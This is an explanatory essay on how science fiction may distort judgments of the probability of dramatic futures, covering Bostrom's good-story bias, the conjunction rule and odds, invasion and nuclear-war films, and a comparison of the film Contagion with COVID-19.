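# How science fiction distorts the apparent likelihood of dramatic futures, and why correcting the distortions does not make a story a forecast

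## What a story does and what a forecast does

Good-story bias is a suspected tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks* (2002). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) describes a related error, generalization from fictional evidence, which is drawing conclusions about the real world from invented events. Both men were mainly worried about very large and unfamiliar events, such as human extinction. There is little or no record of past cases of such events, and much of what people have come across about them is fiction.

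The screenwriter of a film in which a few heroes drive off an alien invasion has to decide who the heroes are, where the ships land, which weapon works and who dies. An astronomer asked for the chances of several futures over the next century might give 95% to no contact with aliens, 4% to a signal and nothing more, and 1% to everything else, including every possible invasion, filmed or not. (These numbers are invented.) She doesn't pick one future, but she tells the reader how likely she thinks each possibility is. The film shows a single future in great detail, with no indication of its likelihood.

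### Beliefs that come in degrees

Probability here means a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something given what she knows, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). Someone who packs a raincoat because she thinks rain is 70% likely is using probability this way, even though the day will turn out either wet or dry. Bostrom uses the same notion, which he calls the "best current subjective estimate". For example, before the first atomic explosion there was some concern that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk that existed at the time, because people had to decide based on what they knew, and that did not rule the disaster out.

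A forecast gives the probability of each of several possible outcomes. For a football match, it might give 50% for a home win, 20% for a draw and 30% for an away win. This assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes is called a probability distribution. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so a forecaster who raises one must lower at least one other.

In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The students then said what probabilities they would have given to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four of the groups had been told how the conflict ended, each with a different ending, and the fifth had been told nothing about the ending. Each group that had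 heard an ending gave it a substantially higher probability than any other group did. The students were reading history, not fiction, so the result does not bear directly on films, but it suggests that people find it hard to judge how likely each outcome was once they have been told that one of them happened.

A story tells a path, which is one fully specified sequence of events. "The bus was late, I missed the train, and I got to work at 9.25 with wet shoes" is a path. A distribution over the same morning might assign 85% probability to arriving on time and 15% to arriving late, without including details like the wet shoes. A scenario is between the two. It describes a possible future that the writer wants others to consider but does not necessarily predict. A family that discusses what it would do if the boiler failed in January has a scenario, even if it thinks the boiler is fine.

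Adding detail to a path cannot make it more probable. This follows from the conjunction rule, p(A and B) ≤ p(A), which means that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. Yudkowsky gives the example that in a sample of 1,000 women, there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

People break this rule even when money is at stake, obvious as it sounds. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who did much of the research that Yudkowsky draws on, offered 125 undergraduates a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked one of three sequences and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with one more green in front, and 65% of the students chose it. Yet whoever rolls the longer sequence has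 also rolled the shorter one. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of 2/243, or about 0.82%. The extra green multiplies this by 2/3, which leaves about 0.55%. Students were drawn to the longer sequence because it has more green in it and so looks more like the die.

A story with enough details can be improbable even when each detail is very likely. If seven independent events each have a probability of 90%, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate such probabilities and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven unlikely events will happen. If those events are independent and each has a probability of 10%, that chance is about 52%. The rule only compares a claim with its own parts, so it does not imply that a detailed account of a war is less probable than a vague account of a plague,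 because neither contains the other.

The last basic term is availability, the psychological tendency to judge an event more probable the more easily examples of it come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". Availability may also distort judgments of danger. In research that Yudkowsky summarises, people thought that accidents kill as many people as disease does, when disease kills about 16 times as many, and they wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes as a cause of death. In a follow-up study of deaths reported in two newspapers, people's errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective coverage, at 0.85 and 0.89. These correlations do not establish that the coverage caused the errors, or that fictional events would have a similar effect, since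 the newspapers were reporting real deaths.

### Odds, and how evidence changes them

Odds express a degree of belief as the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false. A 75% chance of rain is odds of 3:1 in favour, a 50% chance is 1:1, and a 90% chance is 9:1. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two. President Kennedy is said to have once put the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even", a remark Bostrom quotes. As odds, that is between 1:2 and 1:1.

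The reason for bothering with odds is that evidence acts on them by simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Imagine a woman in an office without windows who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining, or odds of 1:4. A colleague walks in with an umbrella. He carries one on nine rainy days out of ten, but also on three dry days out of ten, so he is three times as likely to have one if it is raining. Her odds therefore go from 1:4 to 3:4, and her probability rises from 20% to about 43%, so she should still think rain is less likely than not. If she had started from odds of 1:99, seeing the umbrella would have raised them only to 3:99, or about 3%.

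Another colleague carries an umbrella every day. He is equally likely to arrive with one in rain and in sunshine, so the multiplier is 1 and her odds should stay where they were, however vividly she imagines the umbrella. To use a film as evidence about the future, we likewise need to know how likely a studio was to make it if events of that kind are coming, and how likely if they are not.

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds in turn. Reports from two colleagues who each looked out of a window count as two pieces of evidence, but reports from two who heard the same radio bulletin count as little more than one. Long chains of evidence are easier to count in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, which is enough to turn odds of 1:1,000 into roughly even odds.

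Stated odds can also be checked against results to find out how wrong a person's forecasts are. If a person is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the things they give odds of 9:1 will turn out true. Most people are not well calibrated, at least when they give high odds. Fischhoff, with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked people to pick the more frequent of two causes of death and state the odds that they had picked correctly. Yudkowsky reports that people were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of 3:1. When they gave odds of 100:1, they were right 73% of the time, where about 99% would have been appropriate. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of only 9:1.

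### Two claims and their origin

The concern about science fiction rests on two independent claims. The first is that stories contain distortions, or systematic differences from what happens, such as the enemy who can be beaten. The second is that correcting for these distortions is not enough, because a story has no probability distribution. Even if a studio made films whose endings matched the real frequencies of victory and defeat, each film would still follow a single path. Neither claim is about audiences. For good-story bias to exist, people must also carry the distortions into their own estimates, and that psychological claim needs its own support.

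Bostrom's paper, which he first wrote in 2001 and published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002, is about existential risks, which he defines as threats that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He gives good-story bias one paragraph, in a section titled "Psychological biases?". He supposes that films, television and novels shape our intuitions about which futures are realistic. If they do, we should suspect that we overrate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Bostrom says this bias "could be quite powerful", and later calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

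*Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, says that Yudkowsky first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, but does not identify the talk. The revision history at LessWrong (2009) shows that the entry dates from 2009 and that an editor added the mention of the talk only in November 2021. The talk may have been at a meeting of nanotechnology enthusiasts in Palo Alto. The preliminary programme for the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003) lists Yudkowsky as speaking on 4 May about self-improving software and the risks of a sudden jump in computing power. It does not mention fiction, and the organisers asked for no media write-ups, so this is only a guess.

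The phrase was in use by 31 August 2006, the date on the draft of Yudkowsky's chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. There he ties it to Bostrom's idea, which he calls "hypothesized". He gave a fuller statement in an essay posted on 16 October 2007, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now on the site Read the Sequences. The essay quotes Bostrom on the films that nobody makes, accepts that fiction has specific distortions, and adds the claim about probability distributions.

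Neither author ran an experiment. Bostrom reasons from his supposition. The 2007 essay relies largely on what Yudkowsky had noticed in conversation, for instance that more than half the time people responded to the subject of advanced AI by naming the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The 2006 chapter cites other people's experiments on other questions, mainly on anchoring, the pull that a starting number exerts on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at a low number, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Yudkowsky asks how much more we should expect from a whole book or a television show if a number from a wheel can do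 that. The question is reasonable, but the wheel experiment cannot answer it. Answering it requires studies that compare the estimates of people who have read a detailed scenario or watched a film with those of people who have not.

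## The invasion that human heroes defeat

Bostrom's example of a future that makes too good a story is human heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) was the model for many such stories. Martians land near London, rout the British army with a heat ray and poisonous smoke, and then die of infections from earthly bacteria. In the film *Independence Day* (1996), alien ships as wide as cities destroy New York, Washington and Los Angeles. A satellite engineer plants a computer virus in the mother ship, which disables the other ships' shields, and a crop-duster pilot flies his jet into the main weapon of one of them. *The Terminator* (1984) takes place mostly in the Los Angeles of its day, but its plot depends on a future robot war. A military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war, and its machines hunt the survivors until John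 Connor organises the survivors and wins. Skynet then sends a robot back in time to kill his mother before he is born, and she crushes it in a hydraulic press.

Susan Sontag's 1965 essay "The Imagination of Disaster" describes the formula of the previous fifteen years' science fiction films. In the typical plot, something arrives, few people believe the first witness, and destruction follows on a grand scale. Scientists and soldiers confer, and a last weapon or discovery drives off the threat. In a passage reprinted by Slate (2013), Sontag wrote that the films relieve boredom through "dangerous situations which have last-minute happy endings" and also accustom us to fears we could not otherwise bear. *The Imagination of Disaster 2.0*, in PopMatters, summarises her complaint that the concerns behind the films may be valid but the conclusions are formulaic and unsatisfactory. Sontag was writing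 about how films treat the fear of nuclear war and did not address how likely their plots were, but we can consider that question by examining what each part of her formula requires.

### What each part of the plot requires

A warning gives the characters time to be afraid and to prepare, and without one the story would be over in one scene. Wells's astronomers see flashes on Mars before the first cylinder lands, and the ships in *Independence Day* hang over the cities for hours before they fire. But by the conjunction rule, an invasion with a warning can't be more probable than an invasion of any kind. Attackers who could strike without notice would have good reason to do so, so requiring a warning may exclude a large share of the possible cases.

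These stories also need survivors. The film scholar Mick Broderick, in *Surviving Armageddon* (1993), quotes Nicholas Meyer, who directed the nuclear war film *The Day After* (1983). Meyer thought film-makers put people in the future because the films would be much duller without them. He also noticed that the films therefore assume, before anyone has looked at the evidence, that "in some form (however diminished and mutilated) we'll survive".

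The enemy has to be roughly a match for the heroes, because few people would watch a two-hour film in which humans can't hurt the enemy at all. When the enemy comes from another star, this is probably the least realistic part of the plot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that visitors able to make the journey could be anywhere from zero to a million years ahead of us in technology, with every lead equally likely. The chance that they are less than a hundred years ahead is then 1 in 10,000. Even a hundred years would be a large lead, as it would be for an army of 2020 fighting one of 1920. The robots in *The Terminator* come from human technology, so a closer match is easier to believe. Still, it seems unlikely that Skynet could kill most of humanity with nuclear weapons but fail to defeat survivors who live in ruins and fight with rifles.

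A hidden weakness lets the weaker side win. The weakness has to exist, the enemy must have failed to fix it, and the heroes must find it in time. If each of these had a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Wells's story needs only the first two conditions. His Martians have no resistance to bacteria, but no human discovers this or uses it. People destroy a few of the Martians' machines and otherwise survive by luck, so the oldest of the three stories is not strictly one in which human heroes win.

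In *Independence Day* and *The Terminator*, by contrast, a handful of people decide the outcome. *Biases Of Fiction*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, discusses fiction's preference for this kind of plot. Most of the post summarises advice to beginners from a man who had taught professional writing at the University of Oklahoma for more than twenty years. He says characters need stronger traits and clearer motives than real people have. They should fight when they meet resistance, and their actions should settle the outcome, although much of what happens in real life is accidental. He calls coincidence "deadly", especially when it helps a character, because readers won't believe it.

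Hanson concludes that motives and plans determine more in fiction than in life, and that chance and large social forces determine less. He adds his own point that stories reward good acts more often than the world does. Food supplies, an epidemic or the number of factories still standing might decide a real war against invaders. A writer who followed the teacher's advice would have to push these into the background and let the pilot win the war.

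The advice is decent evidence of what one experienced teacher thought would work in a story, but neither he nor Hanson counted anything. Hanson also offers the opinion that many of our biases come from expecting life to resemble fiction. His examples concern how people handle disagreements and confrontations, not how they judge the chance of a disaster.

The last requirement is an ending, preferably a meaningful one. Robert Torry (1991), a scholar of film and popular culture, found that several films from the years of the first hydrogen bombs treat the threat of apocalypse as an opportunity to fulfil a promise central to America's national mythology. Real disasters need not offer such an opportunity or end at a convenient point. Famine or a second fleet could still follow an invasion that people had repelled, so whether repelling it counts as a victory depends on when the account ends. *The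 Terminator* closes with Connor's mother preparing for a nuclear war that she now accepts as certain. In the 1991 sequel, the characters try to prevent the war, and Broderick finds the ending ambiguous about whether they succeed.

### How familiar films could mislead

These requirements explain why the stories look as they do. Bostrom's argument is about what happens next, in the minds of people who have seen a lot of them. It runs as follows:

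1. Much of what people come across about the future is fiction or other entertainment.
2. Suppose that this material shapes their sense of which futures are realistic.
3. Some futures are no fun to watch. Bostrom asks when his reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation taking its place.
4. The futures that people have watched will feel more familiar than the ones they haven't, and so more real, even where they are much less probable.
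5. Anyone who suspects this of themselves should lower the probability they give to dramatic futures and raise it for boring ones.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Experiments, such as those on *The Day After Tomorrow*, can test whether films change their viewers' estimates. The third step is a claim about which films exist, so one could check it by counting them. The fourth closely resembles the availability heuristic, but with invented events in place of remembered ones.

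Bostrom concludes that, among existential risks, we should shift probability towards those that are hard to turn into a story that sells. He also thinks the probability of existential risks as a group should "possibly" go up.

His own classification gives an idea of which risks would gain. He calls sudden extinctions "bangs". In a "crunch", people live on but something permanently prevents them from developing much further, and in a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value. Crunches and whimpers have no obvious villain or last battle. Some bangs would also be hard to film, such as somebody turning off a computer simulation that we are living in. An alien attack is easy to film, but he considers it highly unlikely that an extraterrestrial civilisation will kill us in the near future.

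Invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose that a sudden extinction is ten times as probable as a repelled invasion. Suppose also that the selection ratio, which is how many times more often writers tell one kind of future than another relative to their real probabilities, favours the invasion by 500 to 1. Then:

invasion films ÷ extinction films = (1 ÷ 10) × 500 = 50

A viewer who watches 51 of these films will on average see 50 repelled invasions and one extinction. If she takes the films as a fair sample of the future, she will think a repelled invasion is 50 times as probable as extinction, when it is only a tenth as probable. Her estimate is too high by a factor of 500, which is the selection ratio, and the error would be the same whatever the true probabilities were.

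Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and she could not work them out from the films alone. She would see the same 50 to 1 ratio if the two futures were equally probable and the selection ratio were 50. Correcting for selection therefore requires an independent estimate of either the selection ratio or the relative probability of the two futures.

### Whether the total risk goes up or down

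The example compares only two futures, but the probabilities of all possible futures must add up to 100%. This makes Bostrom's second conclusion much less secure than his first.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone gives the next century a 5% chance of a dramatic threat that people defeat, a 5% chance of a dramatic threat that kills everyone, a 1% chance of a sudden extinction of a kind nobody makes films about, and an 89% chance of none of these. Her total for extinction is 6%. She then hears about good-story bias and halves both of the dramatic figures, which leaves 5 percentage points to reassign. If she gives them all to the sudden extinction, her total rises to 8.5%. If she gives them all to "none of these", it falls to 3.5%. If she divides them between those two outcomes in proportion to her original figures, it falls to about 3.6%, because nearly all of the 5 points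 go to "none of these".

Sudden extinction and an uneventful century are both rarely filmed. *Who killed the world?* (2024), The Pudding's visual essay on eight decades of science fiction, quotes the novelist Michael Crichton: "If you imagine a future that's wonderful, you don't have a story." Bostrom could reply that sudden extinction deserves more than its proportional share of the spare points because it is so rarely filmed. But if dullness is the reason for raising a probability, it applies at least as well to a hundred years of slow improvement and ordinary trouble. Sudden extinction still gains relative to the dramatic kind in all three versions of the example, so Bostrom's first conclusion doesn't depend on where the points go.

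Fiction also contains many catastrophes, and not all of them end well. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), a history of the study of existential risk by SJ Beard and Emile Torres, traces stories of natural human extinction back to the early nineteenth century. In Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's 1805 novel, infertility slowly empties the world. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) describes a lifeless Earth, and in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) a plague and other disasters kill everyone except the narrator. Film-makers have been inventing ways for mankind to face extinction for well over a century, according to BFI's *A potted history of the end of the world (on screen)*.

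If all this makes disaster in general feel familiar, viewers may overrate extinction along with everything else, and a correction should lower the overall estimate. But if people mainly learn from films that somebody always survives, they may underrate extinction. Beard and Torres accept that Bostrom's point limits the scientific value of such fiction. They also credit fiction with drawing the attention of scientists and the public to long-term dangers, which is different from changing how likely people think those dangers are.

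Bostrom names two exceptions to what he calls a bias towards happy endings, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Both are about nuclear war, but neither is an example of the film he says nobody makes, because the characters get a warning that leaves time for a story. In *On the Beach* people in Australia wait months for the fallout to reach them, and in *Dr. Strangelove* generals and politicians argue about the bombers on their way to Russia. There are also people left when the films end. Gizmodo hesitated before including the film of *On the Beach* in a list of films in which the world really does end, because its characters are still alive in the last scene, though doomed, and it noted that *Dr. Strangelove* hints at a few survivors underground. These exceptions show only that a studio can sell an unhappy ending when the characters have some warning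 of it.

### Counting the endings

The third step of Bostrom's argument would be better supported if someone had counted how disaster stories end. The Pudding comes closest, with an analysis of the 200 science fiction films and television shows that received the most votes from IMDb users in each decade since the 1950s. In most of the stories from the 1950s, the protagonists work out how to deal with the threat and leave the world better than they found it. Recent stories are much more likely to begin in a world with economic inequality and widespread suffering, but their protagonists generally improve it too.

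The count has weaknesses. A language model, ChatGPT-4o, classified the plots, and the author checked only samples of its answers by hand. Some of the categories are matters of judgment. "The protagonists make the world better" is also a looser description than "humanity survives" or "the heroes defeat the enemy", so the count doesn't give a ratio of repelled invasions to extinctions. Choosing the titles by votes does suit this question, because it favours films that many people have seen, which are the ones that could have become familiar.

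Broderick's survey is older and narrower, but he compiled it himself. He sorted films about nuclear war, from the 1940s to the early 1990s, into four groups. His list has about 190 entries, and about 120 of them take place long after the war, among survivors or their descendants. He discusses only eight films, about 4% of the list, as "terminal", meaning they portray the end of the human species. He concludes that the genre has been about survival more than disaster, and that its most important development in the 1980s was the lone warrior who rescues a small community from marauders.

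The survey also distinguishes surviving a threat from defeating it, which Bostrom's example combines. Nearly all of these films have survivors, but in most of them nobody prevents the war. The lone warriors of the 1980s do win, but they beat marauders, long after the bombs have fallen. Films about time travel to or from a world after nuclear war are gloomier. Broderick writes that a few of these offer hope of a rebirth in the far future, and that the others have fatalistic or ambiguous endings. He also disputes Sontag's view that science fiction films contain no social criticism. By his account, many nuclear films openly warn against the war they depict, and several portray fallout shelters and civil defence as useless. Someone who learned about nuclear war from this genre might be too confident that people would survive it, and quite possibly not confident enough that anyone could prevent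 it.

Even with a perfect count, calculating the selection ratio would require knowing how often a real nuclear war would leave no survivors, which Bostrom treats as an open question. If such a war would kill everyone 4% of the time, the films Broderick counted show extinction in about the right proportion.

A third study, Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza's *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, counted causes rather than endings in disaster blockbusters from 1956 to 2016. ZME Science reports that ten of the films, or 17%, dealt with environmental catastrophe, which implies a sample of about 60. It also reports that corporate greed was the most common theme or villain. UCLA, where both researchers worked, quotes their finding that none of the environmental films drew on insights from environmental science or ecology. Kareiva thinks ignorance may turn out to be a worse enemy than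 greed. This fits Hanson's list well, because a writer can give greed to a character whom the hero then defeats, but it is hard to stage a fight with a gap in what ecologists know.

### Boring apocalypses

Bostrom's unfilmed extinction is dull because it is over too quickly, but other futures would be dull because they are slow and no single event in them is obviously the disaster. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas try to describe these in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024). They accept Bostrom's definition of the outcome to avoid, but they think researchers have concentrated too heavily on single, explosive events that lead straight to it. They argue that indirect routes over longer periods would be just as deadly and potentially more likely.

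Their starting point is a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes us more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. If a new disease attacks wheat, the disease is the hazard, a population's dependence on wheat is its vulnerability, and the population's exposure depends on how many of its fields the disease can reach. Risk is the product of all three, so halving any one of them halves the risk.

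In the invasion plot, nearly everything depends on the hazard. The danger arrives from outside and is gone once the heroes have destroyed it. Liu and colleagues are more interested in the other two terms, vulnerability and exposure, which they sort by origin. Some vulnerabilities and exposures exist because of what human beings are or where we live. Others exist because people did nothing, acted badly, or created them on purpose.

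One of their illustrations is AI surveillance. It could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents, and it could make nuclear deterrence less stable by revealing the location of nuclear forces that had been safe from attack. In this account, nobody has to want a catastrophe for one to happen, and there is no single enemy for heroes to defeat. A screenwriter could make a film about any one of these consequences, but would have trouble showing how they combine.

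They also worry that governments may adopt a simple solution, such as funding better vaccine production, and then feel safe even though it removes only one route to disaster. The invasion plot encourages the same mistake, because in the film exploiting one hidden weakness is enough to defeat the invaders.

This is a useful list of what the invasion plot leaves out, but it is weaker evidence that the omitted futures are probable. Liu and colleagues base their phrase "potentially more likely" on the number of routes, and they do not estimate how often a slow accumulation of failures would end in extinction rather than a bad century followed by recovery. Nobody can calculate that from the formula without numbers for the vulnerability and exposure of humanity as a whole. Bostrom's argument gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that a dull future is far-fetched, but the fact that nobody would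 pay to watch a disaster is not evidence that it will happen.

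## Contagion and the pandemic that followed

*Contagion* (2011) is a disaster film whose makers set out to avoid the usual exaggerations. An American businesswoman, Beth Emhoff, catches a new virus at a casino in Macau and takes it home to Minneapolis, where she and her young son die. The virus has killed 26 million people by the time a vaccine is available. The film's heroes work for public health agencies. The director, Steven Soderbergh, and the screenwriter, Scott Z. Burns, took scientific advice from an early stage, so the film is useful for finding distortions that remain after the obvious ones are removed. COVID-19 arrived less than nine years later, so the film can be compared with a real pandemic.

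### What the advisers contributed

Burns consulted many specialists. Three were senior advisers, according to Wallis's (2011) interview, *Mailman School Virus Hunter Ian Lipkin Puts Science on Screen in "Contagion"*. They were Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who had helped to eradicate smallpox; Laurie Garrett, who had written a book on emerging diseases; and Ian Lipkin, who searches for new viruses at Columbia University. Lipkin had been wary of the project because, as he explained in *The Real Threat of 'Contagion'* (2011), every few years a film-maker seemed to imagine a virus that turned people into zombies, or scientists who found a cure impossibly quickly.

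Lipkin told Wallis that the filmmakers adopted the advisers' early suggestion that the virus come from an animal. He and a colleague designed it by splicing together the genetic sequences of real bat and pig viruses. Their inspiration was Nipah, a virus that passed from bats to pigs to people in Malaysia in the late 1990s and killed more than 100 people. Lipkin also reviewed the film's maps of the virus's spread with air routes in mind. On set he noticed that a dying patient's heart monitor showed a healthy person's readings, and the crew adjusted it.

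In an interview with Friedman (2011), in *Bringing Translational Science to the Silver Screen*, he said that consultants don't control the finished work and shouldn't. He conceded that the film's incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, is too short, and that a vaccine might take six months instead of the film's four, but he considered both points minor.

Other specialists liked much of the film. Its last scene shows how the virus reached people. A bulldozer fells trees where bats live, a bat drops a piece of banana into a pigpen, a pig eats it, and a chef who has handled the pig shakes Emhoff's hand. In *Fact-Checking 'Contagion'* (Kritz, 2020), Rebecca Katz, who teaches global health at Georgetown University, says she often shows this scene to her students. Scientists have disputed how the virus behind COVID-19 first reached people, so it is safer to compare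 the scene with the origins of Nipah or of SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. Investigators traced SARS to human contact with civet cats, which are sold as food in that region.

The film's investigators also use contact tracing, which means finding everyone a patient may have infected. Experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told PBS NewsHour's *'Contagion' Reality Check* (2011) that health authorities use it widely. The false cures were a good guess too. A blogger in the film pretends that a homeopathic forsythia remedy has cured him, and crowds overwhelm the pharmacies. During COVID-19, many people took hydroxychloroquine or ivermectin, neither of which helped patients in large trials.

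### The film beside COVID-19

A LessWrong post, *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, sets the film's plot beside the real pandemic. It imagines a faithful version in which Gwyneth Paltrow, who plays Emhoff, coughs at home for a week or two and then goes back to work. That film would probably have earned much less than the $136.5 million that *Contagion* took. The post's figures are loose in places, however, and it leaves out the vaccine. A closer comparison looks like this:

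| | *Contagion* | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infected people who die | 25–30% | Before vaccines: 0.002% at age 7, 0.06% at 30, 1% at 60, 20% at 90 |
| Time from infection to death | 4 days for Emhoff | 3 weeks or slightly more on average |
| Speed of spread | More than 8 million infected by day 12 | About 4 months from the first infection to lockdowns around the world |
| Public order | Looting, violence and food running out | Panic buying, some shortages, protests against restrictions |
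| Government measures | Curfews, and soldiers who turn families back at a state border | From a sealed city in Wuhan to loosely enforced orders in the United States |
| First vaccine doses for the public | Day 133 | About a year after the first infection |

The post puts the fatality rate of COVID-19 at between 0.005% and 1% for people under 70. Both ends of this range are wrong. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combined antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the virus, with estimates of how many died. The rate was 0.0023% at age 7 and 1% at age 60, where it was rising steeply, so it must have been well above 1% by 69. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) found rates in New York City in the spring of 2020 of 0.06% for adults up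 to 45 and 4.7% for those over 75. The film's virus is more than 400 times as deadly as COVID-19 was for a 30-year-old, but only slightly deadlier than it was for a 90-year-old.

The post also says that people in the film die within 48 hours of infection. Raymond Zilinskas (2011), who directed a programme on chemical and biological weapons and had worked for years on preventing infectious disease, puts Emhoff's death at four days in his day-by-day account of the plot, *Revisiting “Contagion” During a Real Pandemic*. COVID-19 symptoms took about five days to appear. In fatal cases, death came 18 to 20 days after symptoms began in the studies that *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* brings together, and about 16 days after in the early Chinese studies pooled by *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19*.

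### How fast the virus spreads

The film's clearest error is the speed of the spread, and finding it requires no knowledge of COVID-19. Growing from one infection to 8 million takes about 23 doublings, so to get there in 12 days, the number of infected people would have to double every twelve and a half hours. Yet the film's scientists at first estimate an R0 of 2, meaning that each patient infects two others on average. If a patient stays infectious for three days, an R0 of 2 makes the number double about every two days, and 23 doublings take almost seven weeks. On the same assumption, reaching 8 million in 12 days would require an R0 of about 5.

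The CDC and Zilinskas seem to disagree about how fast the virus spreads in Contagion, but their claims are compatible. The CDC was talking about how many places a virus reaches, which can grow quickly even when few people are infected, because one infected passenger is enough to bring it to a new country. Zilinskas was talking about how many people catch it. The CDC told PBS NewsHour that spread to new places around the globe within days was plausible, since SARS had reached 13 countries in less than a month. Zilinskas called the speed impossible. He pointed out that nearly three months passed between the first case of SARS and the first report to the World Health Organization, and that by late March 2003 fewer than 100 people outside the Chinese province where it began had caught it.

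The speed also helps to produce the film's social collapse. Zilinskas thought officials would have had more time to prevent the disorder on a more realistic timetable. He still found it plausible that a severe pandemic could empty the shops and overwhelm the hospitals. Lipkin drew on his memories of deserted streets and food shortages in Beijing during SARS, but Zilinskas noted that civil society did not collapse even in the places that SARS hit hardest.

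COVID-19 can't settle the question, because people who face a 0.06% risk of death may behave quite differently from people who face a 25% risk. The post's claim that Americans could travel freely and hold private gatherings with almost no risk of prosecution also covers only one country. In China, the authorities sealed off Wuhan for 76 days.

### The vaccine as an ending

In 2011 the vaccine seemed the most obviously over-optimistic part of the film. The CDC said that a vaccine for an entirely new virus was unlikely to be developed in four months. Zilinskas objected that nobody had a vaccine for Nipah or SARS, yet in the film two researchers with a little help take 23 days to find one that works on a monkey. Lipkin replied to such doubts in his article that researchers could already use new technology to design many vaccines in days, and that testing and manufacture could also become faster.

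Britain began vaccinating the public against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020. If the first infection was in late November 2019, the date used in the post, public vaccination took nearly three times as long to begin as it did in the film. That was still very fast, and anyone who had taken the lack of a SARS vaccine as a guide would have been too pessimistic.

*Contagion* is less realistic about what happens after the vaccine arrives. Two days after the first doses, the looting has died down and the pandemic is fading, although almost nobody has been vaccinated. McGuire (2021), in *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism*, argues that the film treats the vaccine as the end of the story, after which people more or less resume their old lives. She notes that old plague narratives ended when the disease weakened with the change of seasons, which is a less satisfying ending. In the film, people queue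 eagerly for their dose, and the opposition is mainly one dishonest blogger with a remedy to sell. During COVID-19, many ordinary people with no such motive hesitated or refused.

### Which way the departures lean

COVID-19 was less deadly than the film's virus, but this does not refute the film. Suppose that in 2011 an epidemiologist had given a 5% chance (an invented figure) that the next pandemic would kill more than a fifth of the people it infected. COVID-19 would not have proved her wrong, since she had given a 95% chance to a less deadly pandemic. The film gives no probabilities, so it is even harder to refute.

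The film's fatality rate is also within the range of real diseases. SARS killed 774 of its 8,098 known patients, or just under 10%. MERS, a related disease first identified in 2012, has killed roughly a third of its known patients, and Nipah kills between 40% and 70%. These percentages leave out infected people who were never tested, so they are higher than the death rates among everyone infected. COVID-19 was much less deadly even among known cases, with an estimated fatality rate of about 2% in February 2020.

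But none of those deadlier diseases spread like COVID-19. According to *Microbial pathogens in the movies*, the virus in *Contagion* was meant to combine the lethality of Nipah with the contagiousness of a relative of mumps. By the conjunction rule, a virus with both properties can't be more probable than a virus with either one, and several experts told Medical Xpress (2011) that the combination was very unlikely. Lipkin himself said in CNBC's *Weighing the Risk of a Real-Life ‘Contagion’* (2011) that no existing agent could spread this way and cause so much disease, though one might appear.

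A better test is to compare the film with what specialists thought realistic before COVID-19. They complained about the film's short incubation period, rapid spread, quick vaccine and sudden recovery. Zilinskas added that in the film one senior official, one field investigator and two scientists do nearly all the CDC's work, and that one of the scientists injects herself with the untested vaccine and then visits her infected father. A real response would involve many agencies and many meetings. These departures fit the advice to writers that Hanson summarised, which is to have a few characters' actions decide the outcome.

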